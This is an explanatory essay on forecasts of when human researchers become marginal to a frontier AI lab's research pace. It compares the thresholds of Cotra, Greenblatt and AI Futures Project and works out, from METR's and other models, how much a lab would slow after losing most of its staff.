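# When human staff become marginal to a frontier AI lab's research pace: what the forecasts say

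## What sets a frontier lab's research pace, and what do people contribute to it?

A frontier AI lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. It can improve its next model by using more computing power ("compute") to train it, or by finding better algorithms, data and training methods that get more out of the same compute. Research pace is how fast the lab finds these better algorithms, data and methods while its compute stays fixed.

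Research progress is fast, though outsiders do not know its speed well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the estimates and uses a figure of threefold a year, meaning that a given level of capability takes a third of the training compute it took a year earlier. That figure covers pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text. One estimate for the whole process of building a model is tenfold a year.

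Until recently people did nearly all of this work. AI now does some of it, and several groups of forecasters have estimated when it will be able to do all of a lab's coding, and later all of its research. Whether a lab could then lose most of its researchers without its research slowing much depends on what they contribute and what else limits the work.

### The research loop

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which a fictional lab automates its own research. Its companion document, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), estimates how fast that would go and splits research into two activities. Experiment selection means coming up with ideas, deciding which to try first and interpreting the results. Experiment implementation means writing the code, launching the runs and monitoring them. The results of each experiment inform the choice of the next one.

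The other input is compute. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's picture of a typical month, one big training run takes most of the lab's chips and a number of teams share the rest. Each team does about one small training run a week, with tiny runs in between to find bugs. An idea that works at tiny scale gets a bigger test, and the best ideas go into the big run. While one team writes code, the chips run another team's experiment.

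It is unclear how much compute the experiments take. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to training that did not directly shape any released model. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training that year. Part of this very large gap may come from where each source draws the line between an experiment and a real training run.

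Hours worked are a poor guide to how much people contribute to research. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work. High-level planning took relatively little of their time but was crucial to a project's success, while coding and debugging took a lot of time and looked easiest to automate. An AI could therefore take over most of the hours while people still made most of the decisions. The interviews predate today's coding agents, so the participants' forecasts are dated, but the mismatch between time and importance is a fact about the job.

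*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, attempts a finer breakdown. It lists over sixty tasks in six categories and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement). Epoch AI admits that the ratings are subjective. Because the list is based on human tasks, it may also include some that AIs don't need to do, such as writing a memo summarizing results for colleagues.

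Forecasters call the skill behind experiment selection "research taste". In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later forecast from the group behind *AI 2027*, it covers setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person, compared with everyone being as good as its median person. The median answer was 6.25 times, and 3.25 times when only taste counted. The sample is small, but if the answer is even roughly right, the number of people who leave a lab is a poor measure of what it loses, because so much depends on which people they are.

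### The forecasters' measures

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. A lab that doubles its training compute and triples its efficiency has six times the effective compute. In several models, effective compute is the measure of how capable an AI is.

Uplift is how many times faster work goes with AI than without it. Kokotajlo and Lifland define a version for algorithmic progress as a whole, the "AI R&D progress multiplier". If a week of research with AI achieves as much as five weeks without it, the multiplier is 5. Both cases include the human researchers, so a multiplier of 5 means that a lab would fall to a fifth of its pace without its AIs. It doesn't measure how much the AIs would achieve without the people.

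The automation fraction is the share of research tasks that AI can do without a human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, puts it at 25% to 50% for January 2026 in its research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). METR presents this range as an educated guess.

A time horizon is the length of task an AI can handle, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time at two-hour tasks. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports from METR's data that the horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He then estimates how much work a given horizon would automate, assuming that an AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. Given the distribution of task lengths in METR's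 test suite, each doubling would automate about 60% of the work that still needs a human (30% to 73% across the range he allows).

That conversion depends on how well the test suite covers real research. Epoch AI objects that such suites include tasks like fine-tuning a small model but leave out much of what researchers do, such as coordinating five projects across a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success. If those missing tasks are the last ones people hand over to AI, Tadepalli's 60% is too high.

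### Adding human work to AI work

A model of research pace needs a rule for combining what people do with what AIs do. The simplest is to add them:

labour = people + AI researchers

Whitfill and Wu add human and AI labour together once an AI can fully replace a researcher. A lab with 1,000 people and enough chips to run 9,000 copies then has the labour of 10,000 researchers. Adding people and copies together is wrong if the AI can't fully replace a researcher. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If research labour simply added up, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

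Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, fits the case where AI can do some tasks and not others. If a fraction f of the work becomes instant and the rest goes no faster, then

speed-up = 1/(1 − f)

If AI does 90% of a lab's tasks in negligible time, a job that used to take ten hours takes one. Equivalently, the staff who did the automated tasks move to the remaining tenth, which then gets ten times the attention. The lab's labour gain can't exceed tenfold, however good the AI is at the automated tasks. If the AI is only 30 times faster than people at those tasks, the gain is 7.7-fold. The same formula converts METR's 25% to 50% into an uplift of 1.33 to 2.

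Kokotajlo and Lifland object to using Amdahl's law as a cap on progress. Suppose implementation takes half of researchers' time and AI does nothing to speed it up. If the AI is much better than people at choosing experiments, progress can still more than double, because each experiment is worth more. They are right, because Amdahl's law describes how fast a fixed list of work gets done, and choosing better experiments changes the list. But this applies only if the AI's judgement is better than that of the people who now choose, so the cap still holds for an AI that codes brilliantly but has mediocre judgement about experiments.

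### Adding compute

Ten times the labour is not ten times the research, because the experiments still have to run on the same chips. METR's model handles this with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard tool in economics that multiplies the inputs after raising each to a power:

research pace = labour^a × compute^b

METR guesses that the labour exponent, a, makes up between 12% and 35% of the sum of the two exponents. Automating 90% of its tasks gives a lab ten times the labour, but if a is 0.2, its AI improves only 1.6 times as fast as before (10^0.2 ≈ 1.6). If the exponents add up to 1, METR's range gives a speedup of 1.3 to 2.2 times for the same increase in labour. Going from 90% to 99% automation multiplies labour by ten again and, with a still at 0.2, brings the pace to about 2.5 times the original.

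These exponents are uncertain, and nobody has measured how much a lab would slow down with a tenth of its compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked AI safety researchers how much their own work would slow down, and six gave a median answer of 60% of their current pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered that to 40% for frontier labs, whose work uses more compute. METR's exponents imply a much larger slowdown, to between 13% and 30% of the current pace.

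Cobb-Douglas also has a feature that some modellers dislike: with enough labour, research can go as fast as one likes on a fixed stock of chips. A more general formula, constant elasticity of substitution (CES), makes that optional:

research pace = (w × labour^r + (1 − w) × compute^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here w is the weight on labour, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, says how well plenty of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. At σ = 1 the formula turns into Cobb-Douglas. Above 1, extra labour is a decent replacement for missing compute. Below 1, the scarce input sets a ceiling. With labour's weight at 0.2, today's pace at 1 and compute unchanged, the arithmetic comes out like this:

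| Rule for labour and compute | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| Adding (0.2 × labour + 0.8 × compute) | 2.8 | no ceiling |
| CES, σ = 2.58 | 2.2 | no ceiling |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | 1.6 | no ceiling |
| CES, σ = 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| Fixed proportions (σ = 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The value 2.58 comes from Whitfill and Wu, who tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that period, and the labs bought much more of it per employee, which suggests that compute can substitute for people. Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimate on the assumption that progress depends on how many experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its best model. Such experiments need more compute as models grow, and the estimate dropped to roughly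 zero, the bottom row of the table. Both estimates rest on 27 data points and on the assumption that research compute was always a third of training compute, which Whitfill and Wu call their coarsest variable. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that a lab with abundant coding labour can save compute by checking every experiment for bugs before it runs, stopping failing runs early and redesigning projects to need smaller runs. They guess that coding 100 times faster would make algorithmic progress about 5 times faster, which is well above what the lower rows of the table would allow. AI Futures Project expects further improvements in coding to matter less and less as experiment compute runs short.

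Substitution between tasks also matters. Amdahl's law is the strict case in which extra work on one task never makes up for a shortage on another, and METR chose it as a conservative assumption. Tadepalli gives the general ceiling on labour as (1 − f)^(−1/(1 − σ)), where σ now refers to tasks. At 90% automation (f = 0.9), the ceiling is 10 with no substitution, about 32 with the slight substitution that METR attributes to the AI Futures Model, and about 370 at Tadepalli's own central value of 0.61. A lab reaches those ceilings only with unlimited AI labour. Even then, the limit from compute, represented by a labour exponent of 0.2, would reduce them to gains in research pace of 1.6, 2.0 and 3.3 times, removing most of the disagreement about tasks.

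### Why a date for an ability is not a date for sparing people

Forecasts of AI research mostly predict when an AI will be able to do a given job at a given cost. Cunningham and colleagues define R&D as automatable when AI can make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at equal cost, but they caution that "automatability does not imply automation", since slow adoption or regulation could keep people in their jobs.

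If an AI can do 90% of a lab's tasks, the remaining 10% limit the pace of the whole lab, so the people who do them matter more than before. Under strict Amdahl's law, halving the staff of such a lab still halves its effective labour. Where compute is the main limit on research, however, a lab might lose many people well before any forecast milestone and hardly slow down. Estimating when people can be spared therefore requires comparing the lab with and without them. The thresholds proposed by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra are based on this comparison, but most models of AI progress do not report it.

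## How small must the slowdown be before staff count as marginal?

In a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra set out three thresholds for the automation of an industry. She starts with farming. If nobody could do farm work any more, the tractors, seed drills and combine harvesters would sit idle, and people would starve as surely as they would have in the year 1000. Farming would lose 100% of its output without people, as has always been true of every major industry. An industry reaches adequacy when that loss first drops below 100%, because its machines can make some progress, however slowly, with nobody operating them.

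Parity comes when losing the machines would slow the industry more than losing the people would, though people may still be much better than machines at important parts of the work. At supremacy, removing the people raises output. Cotra gives the example of chess, where anyone who wants to win as many games as possible per dollar should now use a computer without a human partner. A human-computer team can still draw against a computer if the human defers to the machine on every move, but then the human contributes nothing.

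Cotra had already proposed a test for "full automation" of AI research in her predictions for 2026 on Planned Obsolescence. If the leading AI company fired all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks slowed by less than 25%, AI research would be (nearly) fully automated. She calls the 25% "pretty arbitrary" and says a different number would make the milestone more or less extreme. She imagines that people at such a lab would still set broad goals, each worth several person-years of work, and that thousands of AI agents would run the experiments.

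Whether human staff count as marginal depends on the removal loss, which here means the percentage by which research pace falls when a stated share of them leaves.

removal loss = 1 − (pace after they leave / pace before)

Nobody is likely to measure the slowdown directly, since a lab would have to stop using its human researchers to do so. Cotra similarly expects adequacy, the point at which AIs can only just do research alone, to pass unnoticed because no lab will bother to hand research over to them then.

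### Why the two losses do not add up to 100%

A lab that would lose 80% of its output without its AIs could still lose more than 20% without its people, because the work may depend on both. Farming is an example. Cotra guesses that yields would fall by well over 90% if farmers gave up their machines, and they would fall by 100% if there were no farmers to run the machines. Those two losses add up to more than 190%.

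The loss from removing the people and the loss from removing the AIs add up to 100% when the two groups do the same work independently. A lab with 1,000 researchers and AI copies equal to another 9,000 would lose 10% of its labour without the people and 90% without the AIs. If compute also limits research, the total can be far below 100%. With a labour exponent of 0.2, the same lab would lose about 2% of its research pace without its people and 37% without its AIs. The remaining 61% can't be attributed to either group alone, because compute limits both and either could do most of what they do together.

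### A lab past parity that still needs its people

Suppose people without AI take 100 days to finish a project, with 90 days spent coding and 10 spent deciding what to try and interpreting the results. AI can do the coding in 3 days. If AI does the coding and people do the rest, the project takes 13 days. Without AI it would take 100 days again, so the pace would fall by 87%.

If compute isn't a constraint and people and AIs can't share the decisions, the loss from removing the people depends on how long the AIs would need to make those decisions.

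| AI's time for the decisions | Whole project without people | Removal loss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never finishes | Never finishes | 100% | Below adequacy |
| 97 days | 100 days | 87% | On the edge of parity |
| 50 days | 53 days | 75% | Past parity |
| 14 days | 17 days | 24% | Passes the 25% test |
| 10 days | 13 days | 0% | People add nothing |

In the middle row, the AIs alone are almost twice as fast as the people alone, so the lab is well past parity, but it would still lose three quarters of its pace without its people. Removing the AIs causes an 87% loss in every row, so that loss can't be used to tell which row the lab is in.

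The table stops at zero because a lab that can ignore its staff is never worse off for having them. Supremacy requires staff to use up resources, such as money for salaries or time spent keeping them informed. Cotra's chess example also accounts for the cost of people, since she counts wins per dollar.

There is a general rule behind the second row. At the edge of parity, the AIs alone are exactly as fast as the people alone, and the people alone work at 1/uplift of the lab's current pace. Therefore

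removal loss at parity = 1 − 1/uplift

With an uplift of 2, a lab at parity would lose half its pace without its human staff, and with an uplift of 5 it would lose 80%. Somewhat counterintuitively, the more useful AI has become by the time a lab reaches parity, the more pace the lab would lose by firing everyone.

Cotra describes her 25% test as "somewhat better than parity". That's about right if the uplift is small, and the two are the same at an uplift of 1.33. In the table, however, the AIs have to get about seven times faster at making decisions to go from parity to passing her test. She may still be right that little time separates the two, since she expects AI progress to be very fast by then, but that doesn't follow from the definitions.

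The order can reverse. A lab could be so short of compute that it would lose 10% of its pace without its AIs and 20% without its people. It would pass the 25% test without having reached parity.

### What forecasters mean by "rather lay off"

AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, applies the idea of parity to coding alone. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group says its automated coder milestone arrives when a company would "rather lay off" all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August 2026 it used nearly the same wording, and also described the milestone as the point where a company would rather hire only AIs than only humans to do its coding.

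Other descriptions of the same milestone sound much stronger. The main text of AI Futures Project's December 2025 post describes an automated coder as able to replace a project's entire coding staff, but the exact definition, in a footnote, is weaker. The AI must be as productive alone, in a present-day lab with 5% of the lab's compute, as the human coders would be without AI. A lab that uses AI heavily codes much faster than that, so replacing its coders with such an AI could slow its coding a lot.

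Once a lab would rather lose its coders than its AIs, the harm from firing the coders depends on how much AI speeds up coding. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate, published by AI Futures Project in August, is that coding with both people and AI would at that point be 20 times as fast as coding without AI. The group's full model gives 32 times. At 20 times, if the AIs alone match the coders alone, firing the coders would cut the lab's coding output by about 95%. Its research pace would fall by less, because compute also limits research. Even so, the lab could be desperate to keep both its coders and its AIs.

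The same group's later milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, comes closer to making staff dispensable. AI Futures Project says it would make all human researchers obsolete. The footnote defining it requires research taste as good as the lab would have if all its human researchers were as skilled as the top one. Such an AI would choose experiments better than the actual staff, most of whom are not as good as the top researcher. For coding, the footnote only requires the AI to qualify as an automated coder. An AI that advanced would probably code much better than the minimum, but the definition doesn't guarantee it.

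### Greenblatt's parity and the baseline problem

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, adopts Cotra's definition of parity and makes one part of it more precise. He says a field reaches parity when it would be better off firing all its human workers than going back to AI from around 2020. He adds that people may still be useful in places and that firing them would slow things down somewhat.

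The 2020 date is there because "losing the AIs" is ambiguous. AI labs use AI models as assistants and also in training, for instance to generate data or grade answers. A lab that lost every AI model would have to replace the training methods that no longer worked. Going back to 2020 gives the comparison a fixed starting point, before AI was much help with research, but it doesn't settle what happens to training methods that need a newer model. AI Futures Project avoids most of this difficulty by taking away only the use of AI for coding.

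The choice of baseline affects when a lab reaches parity, but not how much it needs its researchers. Suppose two forecasters agree that a lab without its researchers would run at 30% of its current pace. One thinks the lab would run at 40% without modern AI, while the other also counts the lost training methods and estimates 20%. The lab is then past parity by the second forecaster's estimate but short of it by the first's.

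Greenblatt also uses "full automation" for a stricter threshold, at which firing all the humans would slow AI research by only about 5%. Cotra's use of the term allows a slowdown of almost 25%. AI Futures Project calls its automated coder "full automation of coding", although its footnote describes parity. A reader comparing the three forecasts could easily think they are about the same event.

The table runs from the wording that makes a lab's staff least dispensable to the one that makes them most dispensable.

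| Threshold | Who leaves | Largest removal loss it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | All software engineers | About 95% of coding output at a 20-fold uplift; no limit if the other researchers leave too |
| Adequacy | Everyone in AI research | Just under 100% |
| Parity, in Cotra's or Greenblatt's version | Everyone in AI research | 1 − 1/uplift, so 80% at a fivefold uplift |
| Cotra's full automation | All technical staff | Just under 25% |
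| Greenblatt's full automation | Everyone in AI research | About 5% |
| Supremacy | Everyone in AI research | Below zero: the lab speeds up |

The table lists the automated coder first, even though AI may well reach adequacy earlier, because the coder milestone concerns only coding. A lab with excellent AI coders would still come to a stop if everybody left and the AIs couldn't choose which experiments to run. Parity's place in the table assumes an uplift above 1.33. Below that, Cotra's 25% test is easier to pass than parity.

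### Choices that change the answer

Firing everyone is a much harsher test than firing nearly everyone. If the AIs can't do even one necessary task, a lab with no people loses 100% of its pace, while a lab with a few people left can put them all on that task. Cotra and Lee discuss a similar gap in the physical economy in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, thinks an AI could in theory run a society of willing humans who wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions, a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He also thinks this would take tens of millions of people, far more than the thousand Cotra suggested. A research lab doesn't depend on physical work in places like crawl spaces and telephone poles, so the gap may be much shorter there, but a forecast of when AIs could replace all staff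 is still likely to give too late a date for when they could replace most staff.

Who stays also matters. In the median estimates of three AI Futures Project forecasters, an experiment chosen by a top researcher is worth 4 to 4.35 times as much as one chosen by a median researcher. If the best tenth left first, perhaps for a competitor, the lab could lose more than it would from a large round of layoffs among less able researchers. The estimates are judgements, although two of the three forecasters drew on a new evaluation of research taste.

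Coders are a large group, so leaving them out or counting only them could change the answer. Owen found a mismatch between hours and importance, so losing the coding staff could remove most of the working hours but few of the important decisions. Many researchers also write their own code, which blurs the line between coders and researchers.

Cotra's test measures progress on benchmarks, where scores also rise when a lab trains its models with more compute. If half of a lab's benchmark gains came from added compute and would continue without the staff, its research pace could fall by 50% while its benchmark progress fell by only 25%. Read literally, her test is therefore easier to pass than one that allowed research pace to fall by at most 25%.

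Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is tacit. For example, only the people who run a particular machine know the settings it needs. Cotra replies that either companies will already have trained AI on that knowledge, because automating those jobs is profitable, or the AIs will be good enough at learning to work it out from textbooks and trial and error, though they will do the job badly at first.

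If her first reply is right, the departures would cause little disruption. If only the second is right, the first months after the departures would look terrible, and the pace would then recover. The opposite could also happen. Cotra thinks that the AI agents of 2026, left alone with a lab's research, would probably get stuck and bring it to a halt within weeks. Until then, the lab might look fine because it would still have plenty of planned experiments to run.

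### The test case

These choices must be fixed before a forecast can be turned into a removal loss. The case used from here on is a lab that loses 90% of its research staff. Research staff are everyone who chooses, codes, runs or interprets the lab's experiments, and the departures are spread evenly across jobs and skill levels. The lab keeps its compute and its AIs, and can assign the AIs any work. It can't hire replacements or spend the saved salaries on more chips. The pace used is the settled one, after the lab has reorganised but before its AIs have become any more capable.

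The staff who left count as marginal if the removal loss is below 25%. This uses Cotra's number but not her whole test, since a tenth of the people remain and the measure is research pace. At the cut-off, the lab needs 16 months to do what used to take a year. If its algorithms were improving threefold a year, they would now improve about 2.3-fold. Many people would call that a serious setback for a company in a race. Greenblatt's 5% would delay a year's work by less than three weeks, which is closer to what "marginal" means in ordinary speech. The 25% threshold is therefore lenient, so a lab that fails it clearly still needs its people.

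Greenblatt and Lifland use a similar thought experiment for a different purpose in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. They imagine a lab with the same total compute as today's labs but far fewer researchers and much less calendar time. They argue that anyone who expects that lab to make much less algorithmic progress should also expect a lab with a very large number of automated researchers to make much more.

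Their argument also complicates the case for expecting a small removal loss. A lab might slow down very little after losing 90% of its staff because its AIs can do their work, or because compute was the real limit all along. In the second case, adding millions of AI researchers shouldn't help much either, so someone who thinks researchers are already marginal for that reason can't easily also expect automation to make research many times faster on the same chips.

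## How much would a lab slow if most of its researchers left?

Forecasters seldom publish a removal loss, but some publish formulas that can be used to calculate one. A shortcut in the timelines model behind *AI 2027* and the equations of METR's model both come close to the test case, though neither was built to answer this question. Except where the text credits someone else, every loss below is calculated from these formulas and is not anyone's forecast.

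### A shortcut for halved human progress

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a lab would first have a superhuman coder. They defined this as an AI that the lab can run as 30 agents per human research engineer on 5% of its compute, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the lab's best engineer. In simulations where no such coder has arrived by about 2028, they halved the human-driven rate of progress from then on. This was a simple way to represent their expectation that the number of human researchers would grow more slowly after that point.

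How much that slows the whole lab depends on how people and AIs combine. Let v be the lab's speed with AI, where 1 is the speed of its people alone. If AI multiplies whatever people do, halving their contribution halves everything and leaves 0.5v. If the AIs work alongside people and their output simply adds on, the lab loses only half of the people's original 1, which leaves v − 0.5. Lifland and Jurkovic took the geometric mean of the two:

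speed after halving = √(0.5v × (v − 0.5))

Their simulation code contains the same formula, with a comment that calls the two cases extremes of how AIs and humans could complement each other. Turned into losses, it gives:

| Speed with AI (v) | Loss if AI multiplies | Loss if AI adds | Loss under the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 39% |
| 5 | 50% | 10% | 33% |
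| 10 | 50% | 5% | 31% |
| Unlimited | 50% | 0% | 29% |

The loss under the shortcut never drops below 29%, so a lab that lost half its human-driven progress would fail the 25% test no matter how fast its AIs became. But that floor doesn't justify strong conclusions.

This result comes from the choice of average, which gives half its weight to the assumption that AI multiplies human work and can never replace it. Lifland and Jurkovic's median guesses are that a superhuman coder would speed up algorithmic progress by 5.5 and 8.5 times, respectively. The curve is nearly flat between those values, with losses of 33% and 31%.

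Halving human-driven progress also requires losing far more than half the staff. With a labour exponent of 0.2, a lab without AI would have to lose 97% of its researchers before its pace fell by half. With an exponent of 0.3 it would have to lose 90%, so the shortcut matches the test case only if the exponent is about 0.3. If the exponent is 0.2, losing 90% of researchers cuts the human contribution by 37%. The same averaging then gives a loss of 28% at v = 2 and 24% at v = 5, and the lab passes the 25% test once AI makes it about 3.4 times as fast.

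In May 2025 Lifland revised the model to represent labour directly. Labour and compute now combine into research effort, which the AI multiplier then scales. On that description, if researchers leave, the effort shrinks and the multiplier can't make up for the loss. This is the multiplying case in the table. METR's model has the same property, which follows from its equations.

### METR's equations

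Thomas Kwa built METR's model in about 15 hours as a simpler alternative to the AI Futures Model, with 8 parameters in place of 33. It has three equations:

research output = (L / (1 − f))^a × C^b

yearly gain in S = research output × S^(1 − β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^n)

L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, S is software efficiency and f is the automation fraction. The exponents a and b are the ones introduced earlier for labour and compute. (METR writes α, ζ and v for a, b and n.)

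The L / (1 − f) in the top equation is Amdahl's law again, with everybody working on the tasks that AI can't do. AI labour doesn't appear because METR assumes that AIs are so much faster than people at the tasks they can do that those tasks never delay the research.

The middle equation describes how research output improves software. The parameter β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once a lab's software has become ten times as efficient, the lab needs ten times the research output to keep improving it at the same percentage rate if β = 1, but only twice the output if β = 0.3.

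The last equation is an S-shaped curve in effective compute, C × S. E is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half of all research tasks, and n sets how steep the curve is. The equations form a loop. Better software raises effective compute, which automates more tasks. People can then concentrate on fewer tasks, which speeds up the search for better software.

| Quantity | METR's assumption |
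|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Automation fraction in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Growth in effective compute that takes automation from 50% to 73% | 4.5-fold to 67-fold |
| Labour exponent as a share of a + b | 12% to 35% |
| a + b | 0.8 to 1 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human researchers | Double every year until 2029, then grow 10% a year |
| Compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then ever more slowly, from 2-fold a year in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |

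Kwa got these ranges from other models and from asking around. The simulations draw each uncertain parameter independently, with values near the middle of its range more likely. The median date for 99% automation is in 2032 (late 2032 in METR's summary, mid-2032 in its discussion of the results).

A rough calculation by hand gives a similar date. At the middle of the ranges, going from 37.5% to 99% automation takes about a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. If software efficiency grows 5-fold a year and compute grows 2.6-fold, effective compute grows 13-fold a year and reaches that level in a bit under six years from January 2026, in autumn 2031. The simulations give a date roughly a year later because compute growth slows after 2029 and software gets harder to improve, which automation only partly offsets.

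METR describes three of its assumptions as deliberately conservative: time horizons grow no faster than exponentially, AI approaches 100% automation but never reaches it, and extra work on one task never makes up for a shortage on another. These assumptions make automation arrive later or do less, so they are conservative about dates, but not about whether a lab needs its people. The last two guarantee that there is always some necessary work only people can do.

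### Losing nine researchers in ten

Suppose L falls to a tenth while compute, software and the automation fraction stay where they are. Research output before the departures contains (L / (1 − f))^a, and afterwards it contains (0.1L / (1 − f))^a. Everything except the 0.1 cancels:

removal loss = 1 − 0.1^a

METR's ranges allow a labour exponent from about 0.1 to 0.35.

| Labour exponent | Removal loss | Time needed for what used to be a year's progress |
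|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21% | 15 months |
| 0.2 | 37% | 19 months |
| 0.35 | 55% | 27 months |

The lab passes the 25% test only if the exponent is below 0.125, at the very bottom of METR's range.

The automation fraction has dropped out of the formula. If the same share of researchers leaves, a lab that has automated 99% of its research loses the same proportion of its labour as a lab that has automated half, even though it needs people for far fewer tasks. Take a lab with 1,000 researchers. At 50% automation, they all work on the remaining half of the tasks, which gives the lab the labour of 2,000. If 900 leave, it has the labour of 200. At 99% automation, the 1,000 researchers give it the labour of 100,000, and the 100 who stay give it 10,000. Labour falls tenfold in both cases. Each person who leaves the more automated lab was contributing far more, because AI did all the other tasks.

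The automation fraction does determine how the shrunken lab compares with a lab that has no AI. At 50% automation, the 100 people who stay are slower than the original 1,000 would be without AI. At 99%, with an exponent of 0.2, they are about 1.6 times as fast. The two are level at 90%, where losing nine tenths of the staff slows the lab exactly as much as losing the AIs would. This is a version of parity for a partial departure, and a forecast of the automation fraction can give its date. But the lab would still lose 37% of its pace when the staff left, and competitors who kept their staff would pull ahead of it.

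The calculation assumes that departures are spread evenly across groups of staff. METR's model treats coding and research taste as one skill, so anyone freed from an automated task can move to any other. Real coders may not be able to choose experiments well. If AI has taken over their work and they can't do anything else useful, a lab that let only them go would not slow. If a tenth of every group stays, the number of useful staff still falls by 90%, and the lab slows as much as calculated.

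This loss also assumes a fixed level of AI. A lab that researches more slowly gets better AI later, so its automation fraction falls further and further behind what it would have been. Diminishing returns have the opposite effect, because the smaller lab has used up fewer of the easy improvements. Which effect is larger over several years depends on β and n, and the test case leaves both out.

### How large is the labour exponent?

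Cunningham and colleagues offer an indirect way to estimate the exponent from labs' budgets. If a lab spends its money as efficiently as possible, an extra dollar buys the same amount of research whether it goes to salaries or chips. An input's share of research spending then equals its exponent, which is the percentage by which research effort rises when the lab has 1% more of that input.

Researchers' pay made up around a third of the cost of training models, according to a 2024 estimate they cite. Using that share directly as the labour exponent gives about 0.33, near the top of METR's range, and a 54% loss in the test case. Cunningham and colleagues define research effort so that doubling every input doubles it, and they account for diminishing returns to effort separately. Multiplying the one-third share by METR's 0.8 to 1 for a + b gives an exponent of 0.27 to 0.33 and a loss of 46%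 to 54%.

This estimate is uncertain. The cost of training a model is not the lab's whole research budget, and the share may have changed a lot since 2024. Labs may also misjudge what their inputs are worth, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that the shares would then reflect what a lab believes about its researchers' value. More fundamentally, a cost share describes the effect of a small change in staff, so using it for a 90% cut assumes that the exponent stays constant throughout the cut.

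*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) takes the opposite extreme. Its main model leaves researchers out and makes algorithmic progress depend on experiment compute and on how hard ideas are to find. The labour exponent is effectively zero, and so is the removal loss. This simplification is justified if compute is the main bottleneck, and an appendix considers adding human labour back in. Taken literally, the model implies that a lab could keep up its pace with no researchers left to design experiments. It is a much more reasonable approximation for modest changes in headcount. Omitting labour also rules out runaway progress from better software alone.

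A survey could narrow the range cheaply. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers and the same compute. An answer of 7% more implies an exponent of 0.1, 15% implies 0.2, and 27% implies 0.35. Managers might struggle to tell 15% from 27%, though, and in the test case those answers correspond to losing 37% and 55% of the lab's pace, respectively. A randomised experiment that gave teams different amounts of labour and compute would be more convincing but expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cutting the cost by varying AI labour instead of human labour, which would work only to the extent that the two do the same job.

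### When chips are scarcer than labour

The automation fraction cancelled because METR combines labour and compute with a Cobb-Douglas function, in which the labour exponent is the same however much labour a lab has. The more general CES formula doesn't have that feature. With labour's weight at 0.2 and compute fixed, as in the earlier table for CES, losing nine researchers in ten has these effects:

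| Substitutability of labour and compute (σ) | Loss with no automation | Loss at 50% automation | Loss at 90% automation | Loss at 99% automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 50% | 18% | 2% |
| 0.87 | 41% | 39% | 33% | 26% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 37% | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 2.58 | 23% | 32% | 54% | 79% |

At σ = 0.5, a lab with no automation would slow sharply if most of its researchers left, because chips can't make up for missing people. By 99% automation, it has so much labour relative to its chips that the chips limit its pace, and it could lose most of its people with almost no slowdown. But automation has barely sped up its research either.

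At σ = 2.58, the higher of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, the pattern reverses. Labour can substitute for chips, so automation makes the lab much faster. At 99% automation, most of the lab's pace comes from labour that still depends on a few people, so losing them would slow the lab severely.

According to METR, 0.87 corresponds to the AI Futures Model's median setting. This is close to Cobb-Douglas, and the loss falls only slowly as automation rises.

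Kwa defends the Cobb-Douglas choice by saying that the ratio of effective labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period that matters, which isn't enough to affect the results much. That may be true of the forecast dates, but not of the slowdown from removing researchers, because the ratio differs a hundredfold between the columns for no automation and 99% automation.

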